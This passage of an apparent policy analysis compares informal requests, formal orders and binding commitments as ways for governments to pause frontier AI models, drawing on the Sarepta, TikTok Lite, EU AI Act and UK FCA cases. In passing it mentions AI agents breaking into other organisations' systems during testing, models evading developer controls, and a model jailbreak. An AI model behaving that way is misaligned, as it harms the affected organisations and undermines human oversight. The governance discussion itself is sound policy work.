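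| Slow power, but the regulator asks for only three weeks | 30 | 50% | 40 | 15 | 35 | Agree |

If the regulator can issue an order quickly, the developer agrees to pause as long as it thinks an order is more than 25% likely. If the order would take a year, the developer will have replaced the model with a newer one by then, so the order would cost it only $40 million. Even if the order were certain to come, refusing would cost the developer a total of $55 million, which is less than pausing would. Because AI models go out of date quickly, a slow legal process that would deter a drug company may have little effect on an AI developer.

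The last row suggests that a regulator with weak powers can ask for less. This may be part of why the Korean regulator asked DeepSeek to stop only new downloads.

A regulator can also raise *p* by showing that it is serious. In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) argues that threats are more effective when officials combine them with concrete steps towards regulation, such as hearings or formal letters. He cites research in which official pressure changed companies' behaviour in fields including Swedish textiles and hedge funds. But he notes that private, informal contacts are the hardest for researchers to observe, so the published record probably misses many requests that companies turned down.

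The formula leaves out some motives that make agreement more likely. Executives may believe the regulator, or fear lawsuits if someone is hurt after an official warning. They may also feel the sense of duty that Braithwaite found in nursing homes, though nobody should count on it when hundreds of millions of dollars are at stake.

### A refusal that lasted three days

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can force a drug off the market, but the process can take months or even years, according to WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025). The FDA usually asks companies instead, and they almost always comply.

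On 18 July 2025 the FDA asked Sarepta Therapeutics to stop all US shipments of Elevidys, its gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Two teenage boys had died of acute liver failure after taking Elevidys. After the second death, in June, Sarepta had stopped supplying it to patients who could no longer walk. A 51-year-old man had also died in a trial of a different Sarepta therapy, which used the same engineered virus to carry genes into the body.

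Sarepta refused the same day. In a statement issued at 7:39 p.m. Eastern Time, Sarepta (2025) described an "informal request" received shortly after 2:30 p.m. and complained that it had first heard of the request through the media. The company said it saw no new safety signal in patients who could still walk and would continue to ship to them. On Saturday it wrote to patients' families that the choice of treatment should stay with them and their doctors. The formula makes this refusal easy to understand, because Elevidys was the company's biggest source of revenue (Bloomberg Law, *Sarepta Soars After FDA Says Some Patients Can Get Elevidys*, 2025) and a forced withdrawal was a long way off.

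But the FDA had other powers over Sarepta that it could use immediately. That Friday it halted the company's trials for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, the disease the 51-year-old had, and revoked a designation meant to help Sarepta develop more therapies with the same virus. It also announced that Sarepta had refused. Commissioner Marty Makary told Bloomberg News that the agency was considering revoking Elevidys's approval, according to BioSpace's *Lack of Transparency Tarnishes Sarepta's Sheen as Patient Deaths Trigger FDA Battle*.

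On the evening of Monday 21 July, Sarepta announced that it would pause all US shipments from the close of business on Tuesday. Its chief executive, Doug Ingram, said it had become "obvious" that a productive relationship with the FDA required the pause. The company still needed the agency to approve a new safety label for Elevidys. It did not mention any new safety data in its Monday statement.

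Ingram's explanation is believable, though it also let him avoid saying the FDA had been right about the risk. Customers were also putting pressure on the company. Children's Hospital Los Angeles, one of the largest users of Elevidys, had stopped giving it to patients on Friday, according to Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta, bowing to FDA pressure, pauses shipments of Duchenne gene therapy Elevidys*. Jefferies analysts quoted in BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* thought the pause made sense partly for this reason. Each hospital that stopped on its own reduced the sales Sarepta would lose by pausing.

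Sarepta's shares fell more than 35% on Friday, probably because of the third death and reports of the coming request. The company published its refusal after the stock market had closed, so the fall is weak evidence of how investors judged the refusal.

In the formula, *R* rose sharply over that weekend while *C* fell somewhat. The slow procedure for withdrawing Elevidys probably mattered less than the FDA's immediate control over Sarepta's trials and labels. If so, a regulator can back a request with power over something other than the product in question.

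On 28 July, ten days after its request, the FDA told Sarepta that it recommended resuming shipments to patients who could walk. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* reports that the voluntary hold stayed in place for other patients. The FDA retracted a demand quickly and in public, as Wu said agencies could. The request, if it was a mistake, still did harm, because boys with Duchenne lose muscle every day and new shipments had stopped for nearly a week.

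### What a government facing a frontier developer has

Frontier AI clearly meets Wu's condition of high uncertainty. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect AI to be even harder to regulate than earlier new technologies, partly because institutions tend to recognise exponential trends too late. But uncertainty also makes bad requests more likely, as the dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak suggests.

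For a request to work, the government also needs a reserve power that the company takes seriously and that can take effect before the product is obsolete. The US government has had one since its export-control letter to Anthropic in June 2026. Before then, a developer could reasonably have put *p* near zero. But the letter's legal basis is doubtful, and if a court rejected it, every later request would lose force. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a single defeat can destroy a regulator's image of invincibility. The letter also restricted access to finished models, so it gives little support to a request to stop training one.

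Most of the pyramid's middle steps are missing. Commerce loosened its controls on Anthropic in stages, but when it escalates, it has no obvious step between a phone call and a letter that in practice shuts a product down for everyone. The FDA, by contrast, could halt a trial that same afternoon and leave the company's other products on sale.

No single US agency has the continuing leverage over AI developers that the FDA has over Sarepta. A drug company needs the regulator's approval for each trial, label and new product, whereas an AI developer can launch a model without approval and deals with several government offices that do not always agree. Developers do want federal contracts and to avoid conflict with the government, so *R* is above zero, but its size depends on politics as much as on safety.

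A company must also be able to estimate *C*, so it needs some idea of what would end the pause. While the White House framework remains unpublished, a developer cannot look up the test its model would have to pass. Both June restrictions ended within three weeks, which is reassuring. A developer would agree much more readily if it expected a pause of two or three weeks than if it feared an open-ended ban.

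Governments elsewhere can usually threaten only a developer's sales in their own market, so *K* is small unless the market is large or the developer particularly wants to be there. This may be part of why DeepSeek paused for Seoul and not for Berlin.

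## The case for acting only through formal law

Some lawyers think a government should stop a company only under a legal power that the legislature has granted and anyone can look up, even if that sometimes delays action. They see a company's fear of what the regulator might do next as the problem, whereas Wu, Ayres and Braithwaite treat it as a useful tool. Since June 2026, many people in Washington have made the case for formal law about frontier developers, though with quite different aims.

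### The argument and its premises

The view rests on four premises:

1. When an official who can seriously harm a company asks it to stop, the company has little real choice, so the request works much like an order.
2. Officials should hold that much power only where the legislature has given it to them and set its limits.
3. A request escapes the checks that normally come with an order, such as stated reasons and review by a court.
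4. The legislature can write a power that is quick and flexible enough for new dangers.

If all four are true, a government loses little by keeping to published powers, and the public gains a check on officials.

Most of this argument goes back to "Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority" (1997), an article by Lars Noah, an American professor of food and drug law. He used *arm-twisting* to mean an agency threatening a sanction, or withholding a benefit, to make a company agree to something the agency could not have imposed directly. The company agrees because it needs the agency's goodwill on other matters. It rarely sues afterward, so courts rarely decide whether the agency had the authority, and the agency's real powers can grow well beyond what Congress granted. Noah's definition excludes requests to do what the agency could lawfully order. The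 Korean regulator's request to DeepSeek comes closer to arm-twisting, because the regulator made it before finding any violation.

Some companies are much freer to refuse a request than others. DeepSeek ignored Berlin's request, and Sarepta held out against the FDA for three days. OpenAI, by contrast, received its request within two weeks of the export-control letter to Anthropic. The law firm HSF Kramer warned clients that the threat of sudden export controls made it risky to stay out of the White House's nominally voluntary review of new models. The objection that such requests are coercive is therefore strongest against governments with a credible reserve power, which are also the ones whose requests are likely to stop a dangerous model.

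HSF Kramer also gave advice that illustrates Noah's point about courts. It observed that Anthropic had worked with the government instead of suing over the June order, and suggested that other companies might get faster and better results the same way. That may well be good advice for each client, but if every developer follows it, only outsiders such as Anthropic's customers will ever ask a judge whether the government was entitled to act.

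The claim that legislators and agencies can write workable rules for new technology draws more on Nathan Cortez's "Regulating Disruptive Innovation" (2014), a direct answer to Wu. Cortez studied how the FDA dealt with software in medical devices. The agency drafted a policy in the late 1980s, never finalized it, and withdrew it in 2005, after software had spread through medicine. Cortez concluded that threats and draft guidance produce weak regulation if left in place too long, because the industry develops around the agency's tentative first position and the agency then struggles to demand more. He still thought an agency could use threats briefly as a step toward binding rules, and that an agency afraid of acting too early could limit how long a binding rule lasts.

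Cortez worried that informal regulation would be too weak, whereas most critics in 2026 think it has made the government too powerful. Both could be right about the same system if officials are strict with one company but allow a similar model from another.

### Licensing without a licensing law

Dean Ball alleges informal licensing without consistent rules, and the Center for American Progress makes a similar charge from the left in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the June restrictions and the unpublished White House framework together amount to one.

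The main concern is that officials could abuse their power. They could secretly name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Or the president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor his family had invested in go ahead. Both examples are hypothetical, and the Center concedes that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate. But the argument doesn't depend on a proven abuse, because without published criteria an outsider could not tell a fair refusal from a corrupt one.

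In a 3 August letter to the administration, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five Democratic senators argued mainly from competition. They wrote that customers who cannot predict when an American model will disappear will plan around that risk, and that some will choose Chinese models. Their evidence is thin. They pointed out that an unnamed Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after Fable 5 went offline, but that is weak evidence about customers. They also cited a company that had to use a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because American models refused to help. Those refusals came from the models' own safeguards, and no official had suspended the models.

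The senators' nine questions are more useful than their evidence because together they nearly specify what a published power should contain. They asked what notice a company would get, whether it could submit technical evidence, how long a decision would take, what standard would apply in an emergency, and how the company could appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak, or a flaw the developer can fix, from a capability too dangerous to release. Finally, they asked on what authority officials ask a developer, "formally or informally", to modify a model while holding out an export control as the alternative, and how officials record what was agreed. A government could meet that last demand and still make such requests, as long as it wrote them down.

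### A formal order can be secret too

Anthropic's case suggests that formality alone does not solve the problem, because the June order gave no reasons. Commerce disclosed little more when it lifted the controls. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Lutnick's final letter listed three commitments by Anthropic whose specific terms remain undisclosed. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement should Anthropic "fail to adhere to its commitments", but did not define a failure or promise notice, a hearing or an appeal. This reservation makes the promises look more like conditions than Anthropic's own announcement did.

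So the argument has to be for a particular kind of formal power, one with public criteria, stated reasons and judicial review. Anthropic asked for this on the night it received the order. In *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, Brown quotes its statement that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

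Brown, who writes for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, disagrees with Anthropic about the remedy. She thinks it is naive to expect Congress to find an objective way to direct such a power, because whoever can block a model will be tempted to reward friends and punish critics. She also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called the June order "truly outrageous" but said Anthropic had spent years inviting far-reaching controls.

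Brown objects to any government power to block models, whether officials use it through a phone call or under a statute. She gives no reason to prefer a formal order to a request, and a well-drafted law would not satisfy her. The Center for American Progress and the five senators, by contrast, would accept such a power if Congress created it. These groups sounded alike in the summer of 2026 because they were criticising the same events, but they would disagree over a bill that clearly gave the government this power. Brown's case is also easier to make about Fable 5, where experts doubted the danger, than about a model that everyone agreed was dangerous.

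### What Anthropic has asked for

Since June, Anthropic has made three considerably different proposals for a power to block AI models. Two days before the export-control order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for AI models to undergo technical inspections, as aircraft do. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. OpenAI had published a proposal eight days earlier, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's evaluators could not block a release. The institute also warned that most of what OpenAI's scheme would need, including organisations to carry out the assessments, did not exist yet. A power to block models would need at least as much expertise.

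In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the Commerce Department suspend a model only if the department persuaded a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls. No other department or official could suspend a model.

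The list of risks shows how a formal power can fail to cover a new danger. It apparently would not cover a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon. It probably would not cover many of the break-ins by AI agents that developers disclosed during the summer either, since none of them seems to have come near the thresholds for harm. An official making a request would not be limited to the risks on such a list.

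Safety advocates had other objections. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, pointed out that the judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the independent evaluators and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also have overridden several state AI laws. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic responded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

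The October draft would also have weakened informal requests. Officials could still have called a developer, but the developer would have known that only a judge could force it to stop, and only in extreme cases. In the previous section's formula, *p*, the extra chance of an order if the company refuses, would have fallen sharply for most models. A narrow formal power that excludes all others protects companies from arbitrary orders and makes them freer to refuse requests.

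Amodei went much further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. The government could block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He wanted a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he now wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed.

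Amodei also suggested that an agency stop models that reach certain levels of capability without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, a newsletter for technology investors, calls the combination "something close to a license to train", because the agency could act even where no harm was imminent. That power is far broader than the one in the October draft. It would also give officials a legal option if a developer refused their request to stop training.

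### Whose interests would the law serve?

Amodei's company would be subject to these rules, and it also stands to gain from them. Critics suspect *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asked who would benefit most from his proposals. Timothy Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, had argued in September that AI needed regulation but that nobody should leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei was calling for a slower race while he was winning it.

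The suspicion takes two opposing forms. One is that Anthropic wants rules so strict that competitors cannot afford to follow them. Its June framework gives this only limited support. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, the framework covered only developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and also pass a size threshold, such as generating over $500 million from AI. Small companies would be exempt. A fast-growing rival would face the costs once it met both conditions, but under a capability limit an agency would usually stop the leading company first.

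The other suspicion is that Anthropic wants rules weak enough to protect it from the government. Hashim makes this charge about the October draft, and the text supports him, because Anthropic had lost two models to a sudden order and then proposed a law that would make this very unlikely to happen again. The same history gives Anthropic a good reason to want fair procedure, so its self-interest does not make the argument wrong. But it is a reason to check who could stop a model under each draft and what they would have to prove.

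In his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf made a further objection while discussing Amodei's earlier plan to put outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei had compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November proposal partly answers this objection by adding a power to block. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposal initially had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

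### Where federal legislation stands

Congress has not passed any of the main proposals that would let the government stop a frontier model.

| Proposal | Power to stop a model | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | The government could stop the deployment of risky models | Introduced on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | The government could shut down or restrict risky models | Unveiled on 23 July 2026 |
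| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's bill (Senate) | The government could block the release of some unsafe models; the developer could challenge this in court | Still under negotiation in October |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce could ask a federal judge to suspend a model | Circulated privately; Anthropic is revising it |
| Amodei's November principles | The government could block releases, internal use and training | An outline, not a bill |

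The FRONTIER Act would also require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) connects the other House bill to the break-in by OpenAI's models. In August, Congressman Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

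Progress in the Senate was slower. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, cancelled a summer session on AI to work on child safety. By mid-September he and his fellow negotiators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government should have, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Some safety groups and Senator Maria Cantwell wanted the government to play a larger part in reviewing models.

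Sponsors must reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and their Senate leadership has promised to make AI a top priority. Donald Trump could still veto any bill they pass. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected a veto and thought a bipartisan bill possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because she thought Republicans had seen that inaction hurt them in the midterm elections.

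In June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Events since then support the comparison. OpenAI's restricted preview began and ended within two weeks, while Congress has gone half a year without passing a law on the subject. This slowness is a good reason not to wait for a statute when a model looks dangerous now, but it is a weaker argument against having one, since Congress has to legislate only once and could include an emergency power. The Center for American Progress suggests something similar, a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the president.

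## The case for turning the promise into a binding commitment

Anthropic's June 2026 promises to the US government are not binding. Some scholars and lawmakers favour a middle course in which the regulator negotiates a pause, then turns the company's promise into a legal duty. This would give critics of informal requests much of what they want, including a published text, a legal basis and a penalty for breach, and the company could still stop within days.

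In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a general version of this called "enforced self-regulation". A company would write its own rules, the regulator would approve them, and breaking them would be punishable by law. They expected companies to be more committed to rules they had written themselves.

Several existing laws let regulators make a company's promises binding. The EU has used one on TikTok and has another, still largely untried, for AI models. Britain's financial regulator asks firms to apply for restrictions on themselves.

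### TikTok Lite

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest online platforms. The DSA requires these platforms to assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it and to send the Commission a report.

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends. The Commission feared that the rewards programme would be addictive, especially for children, and asked TikTok for the risk assessment. TikTok did not supply it, even after the Commission extended the deadline (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024).

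On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened *interim measures*, which are temporary orders for urgent cases. Article 70 of the DSA lets the Commission issue them when it provisionally finds that a company has broken the law. The Commission said it intended to suspend the rewards programme throughout the EU while assessing the programme's safety, and gave TikTok until 24 April to object, according to CDE Almería's *European Commission initiates second formal procedure against TikTok*. TikTok also risked fines of up to 1% of its annual turnover if it kept missing deadlines to provide information, Nordot reported.

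TikTok itself suspended the programme on 24 April, so the Commission never had to issue the order. The Commission had named the feature, the legal power and the date, so *p* in the formula from the case for asking first (the extra chance of an order if the company refuses) was close to 100%. *C*, the cost of pausing, was small because the programme was only weeks old and ran in two countries, and the main TikTok app was unaffected. Most companies would have agreed on those terms, so TikTok's suspension of the programme is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a request to withdraw its best model.

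For the next three months, TikTok had no legal duty to keep the programme suspended, although the Commission could have revived its threat if TikTok had brought the rewards back. The duty came through Article 71 of the DSA, which lets a company offer commitments while proceedings are open. If the Commission thinks the commitments will secure compliance, it can make them binding by decision and close the case.

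TikTok committed to withdraw its TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to launch any other programme that would circumvent the withdrawal (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). The Commission made both commitments binding on 5 August, 105 days after opening the proceedings. This was the first case it had closed under the DSA.

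A breach of either commitment would automatically breach the DSA, which carries a maximum fine of 6% of annual worldwide turnover. The Commission could also impose daily penalties until TikTok complied. It would only have to prove that TikTok had brought the rewards back or launched a substitute, not that the rewards were addictive.

The promise not to circumvent the withdrawal would be particularly important for AI. A developer could give a withdrawn model a little more training and release it under a new name, so a commitment that covered only the named model might soon have no effect. But a broader commitment would be harder to apply to a model than to an app. Anyone can see whether an app pays users in points, but someone would have to test a new model to find out whether it had the dangerous ability that led to the withdrawal.

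### "Requests" under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar procedure for providers of general-purpose AI models, with stricter rules for the most advanced models. The law describes these models as posing "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm from, for example, cyberattacks or an AI system acting outside human control. The Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office, which can deal with a developer in several ways.

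| Tool | What the Commission can do | What the developer risks by refusing or breaking its word |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Discuss the developer's practices informally | Nothing directly, but the Commission may turn to its formal powers |
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | A fine |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, with access to source code if needed | A fine for denying access |
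| Structured dialogue (Articles 92 and 93) | Discuss safeguards before asking for access or measures | Nothing directly |
| Request for measures (Article 93(1)) | Ask the developer to comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A fine |
| Binding commitment (Article 93(3)) | Turn the developer's offer into a legal duty and declare that no further action is needed | A reopened case; the Act does not list a separate fine |

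The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine in each case, 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to take a measure requested under *Article 93*, so the "request" is really a formal order. Failing to comply is a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission apparently would not have to prove that the developer had broken another rule. The developer could still argue that the request did not meet Article 93's requirement that it be "necessary and appropriate".

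A fine may not always be enough to make a developer comply. If a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, the maximum fine of 3% of its total revenue equals 15% of its annual EU revenue, or about eight weeks of sales there. A developer that expected a withdrawal to last six months might find it cheaper to refuse and pay, unless the Commission could fine it again for continuing to refuse. Under the DSA, the fine can be twice as large, and daily penalties can follow.

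Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". For a stronger measure (restriction, withdrawal or recall), the article requires only that it be necessary and appropriate. Officials describe recall as a last resort, but the article does not limit it in that way.

The commitment procedure is narrower, since only developers of models with systemic risk can use it, and they must offer "mitigation measures". Article 93 lists these separately from withdrawing a model, so a lawyer could question whether a promise to withdraw a model counts as one. It probably does, because taking a dangerous model off the market reduces the risk, but the developer and the Commission would be wise to say so in the commitment.

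The consequences of breaking a binding commitment are also less certain than under the DSA, because Article 101 does not name it as a ground for a fine. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out procedures for these cases, the Commission can reopen a case if a developer does not respect its commitments. The Commission could then try to prove that the developer had infringed the Act, or formally request the promised measure and fine the developer for refusing. Both routes would allow a new dispute, which a binding commitment should prevent.

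The same regulation lets the Commission act urgently, with a power much like the one it threatened to use on TikTok. Since 10 August 2026, the Commission has been able to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it has provisionally found that the developer infringed the Act.

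This power has a weaker legal basis than the one in the DSA, which the EU's legislators wrote into the law. The AI Act's articles on evaluations, requests and fines do not mention interim measures. The Commission added them in rules that the Act allowed it to adopt on "detailed arrangements" and procedural safeguards, and Article 101 does not specifically provide a fine for disobeying them. A developer facing an interim ban could argue that the Commission had given itself a new power. If their lawyers think this argument would succeed, developers will feel less pressure to agree to a pause.

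### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, delayed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but not these powers, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. That exception does not cover new models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

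So far, the Commission has mainly talked to developers and asked them questions. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal dialogue as "a first tool of choice". Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, says that by 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. The AI Office sent developers its first formal information requests on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests.

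In September the Commission publicly mentioned its strongest power. Asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to raise a recall in connection with specific incidents. But Regnier did not name a model or set a deadline, whereas TikTok had received a named target and a two-day deadline. A general reminder like his would raise *p* only slightly.

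In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about the break-ins, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then the Commission had not announced any withdrawal request or binding commitment under the AI Act.

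The Act has an exemption for research, and the break-ins happened during testing, so some legal experts doubt that the Act covers them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If those experts are right, the Commission would have little formal power to back up a request to stop the kind of testing that caused the break-ins.

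Staffing may limit the Commission too. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people shortly before the powers took effect. The policy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In November it joined other groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in an open letter urging the EU to follow its questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where needed. The signatories also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because many of the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers themselves declare.

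Before the powers began, Christoph (2026) thought in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that commitments could become "a powerful tool if used early and transparently". He warned that if the first dialogues produced only vague assurances, developers would conclude that the AI Office wanted to avoid confrontation. The Commission has not announced any commitments under the Act, so it is too early to tell which will happen.

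### Restrictions that British firms apply for

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can bind a firm without closing a case or proving a breach. Financial firms need its permission to operate, and section 55L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets it attach requirements to that permission. For example, it can require a firm to stop taking new customers or selling a particular product. The FCA can impose a requirement on its own initiative, or the firm can apply for one, known as a voluntary requirement.

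The process usually starts when FCA supervisors tell a firm what worries them and invite it to apply for a requirement. The two sides agree on the wording, the firm applies, and the FCA grants the application. If the firm will not apply, the FCA can impose a requirement where, for example, the firm is not meeting its conditions for authorisation or the FCA needs to protect consumers. In urgent cases, the FCA can make the requirement take effect immediately.

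Firms have good reasons to apply for a voluntary requirement, because they get more influence over the wording and avoid a public account of their alleged failings. When the FCA imposes a requirement, it must give the firm a notice with its reasons, and it normally publishes at least part of that notice. A voluntary requirement normally appears on the Financial Services Register, a public database of authorised firms, but the entry generally gives the terms without explaining the FCA's concerns.

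In return, the firm gives up most of its chance to appeal. A firm can challenge an imposed requirement before the Upper Tribunal, an independent court, but it can hardly appeal against a restriction it asked for. It can still apply later to have the restriction lifted and challenge a refusal.

Starling Bank's case shows that a firm can break a restriction it agreed to and that the regulator can then penalise it. After the FCA found serious problems with its controls on financial crime, the bank agreed in 2021 to a requirement not to open new accounts for high-risk customers until those controls improved. But between September 2021 and November 2023 it opened more than 54,000 accounts for about 49,000 such customers. In 2024 the FCA fined Starling almost £29 million for breaching the requirement and for weak checks against sanctions lists.

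The FCA could punish Starling's breach because the promise was legally binding. Starling still broke it for about two years, although banks keep detailed records and the FCA supervises them closely. An internal-use pause at a frontier developer would be harder to supervise, and without regular checks the regulator might learn of a breach only after the danger had passed.

The British method also depends on licensing, because the FCA attaches a requirement to a firm's permission to do business. Frontier developers do not generally need permission to train or release a model. A government copying the method would first have to create something like a licence, or pass a law that let developers accept enforceable restrictions without one.

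### Does a company bargaining under threat really consent?

A company that negotiates under threat does not consent freely in the ordinary sense. TikTok had two days before a likely suspension order, and British firms know that the FCA can impose requirements they decline to request. Lars Noah's criticism of arm-twisting seems to apply here. Making the promise binding could make the problem worse, because it would give legal force to something the company would never have offered without the threat.

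This objection is weaker where the regulator could lawfully carry out its threat. The Commission had a published power to suspend the TikTok Lite rewards, and TikTok had failed to supply a risk assessment that the law required. TikTok was therefore like a defendant who settles a lawsuit to avoid a probable defeat. That choice is not entirely free, but courts routinely enforce such settlements. A binding promise that the US government obtained by threatening another export-control letter would be much harder to defend, because the legal basis of the first letter was doubtful.

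But the TikTok commitment also went further than the order the Commission had threatened. The interim measures would have suspended the programme while the Commission checked its safety, whereas TikTok promised to withdraw it permanently. TikTok's clearest failing was not assessing the risks in advance, which it could in principle have corrected before relaunching the programme. If the Commission had fought the case to the end, it might have won less than it got by agreement. Perhaps TikTok decided the programme wasn't worth defending. Still, a regulator can use commitments to obtain more than it could legally order, particularly since EU courts have reviewed accepted commitments in competition cases less strictly than imposed remedies.

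A commitment can also end a case before anyone establishes the facts. TikTok did not concede that its rewards broke the DSA, according to ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns*, and the Commission closed the proceedings without ruling that they did. Margrethe Vestager, a Commission vice-president, said the decision sent "a clear message to the entire social media industry", but other platforms still did not know which rewards the Commission would consider illegal.

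The missing finding would do more harm in an AI case. If a developer withdrew a model because it could help people make a biological weapon, other developers would need to know what the evaluators had found so they could test their own models for it. Under Article 93, the Commission could accept a commitment during a structured dialogue without first finishing an evaluation. It could reopen the case if the developer had given it misleading information, but that would not help other developers in the meantime.

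The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing a statement of the technical facts alongside the commitment, leaving out details that would help attackers. South Korea's privacy regulator went further with DeepSeek and published its findings on what the company had done wrong.

A safety pause also fits the EU procedures badly because, under both the DSA and the AI Act, the Commission makes a commitment binding when it decides that there is no further reason to act. That suits a permanent withdrawal, but a promise to pause a model for six weeks of tests needs to be binding while the investigation is still open. The British method suits a pause better, because a voluntary requirement can take effect at the start of an investigation and stay in force until the FCA agrees to lift it. To get the same result under the AI Act, the Commission would have to order interim measures or formally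 request a restriction, and the developer would no longer be suspending itself.

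## Is a request faster than an order?

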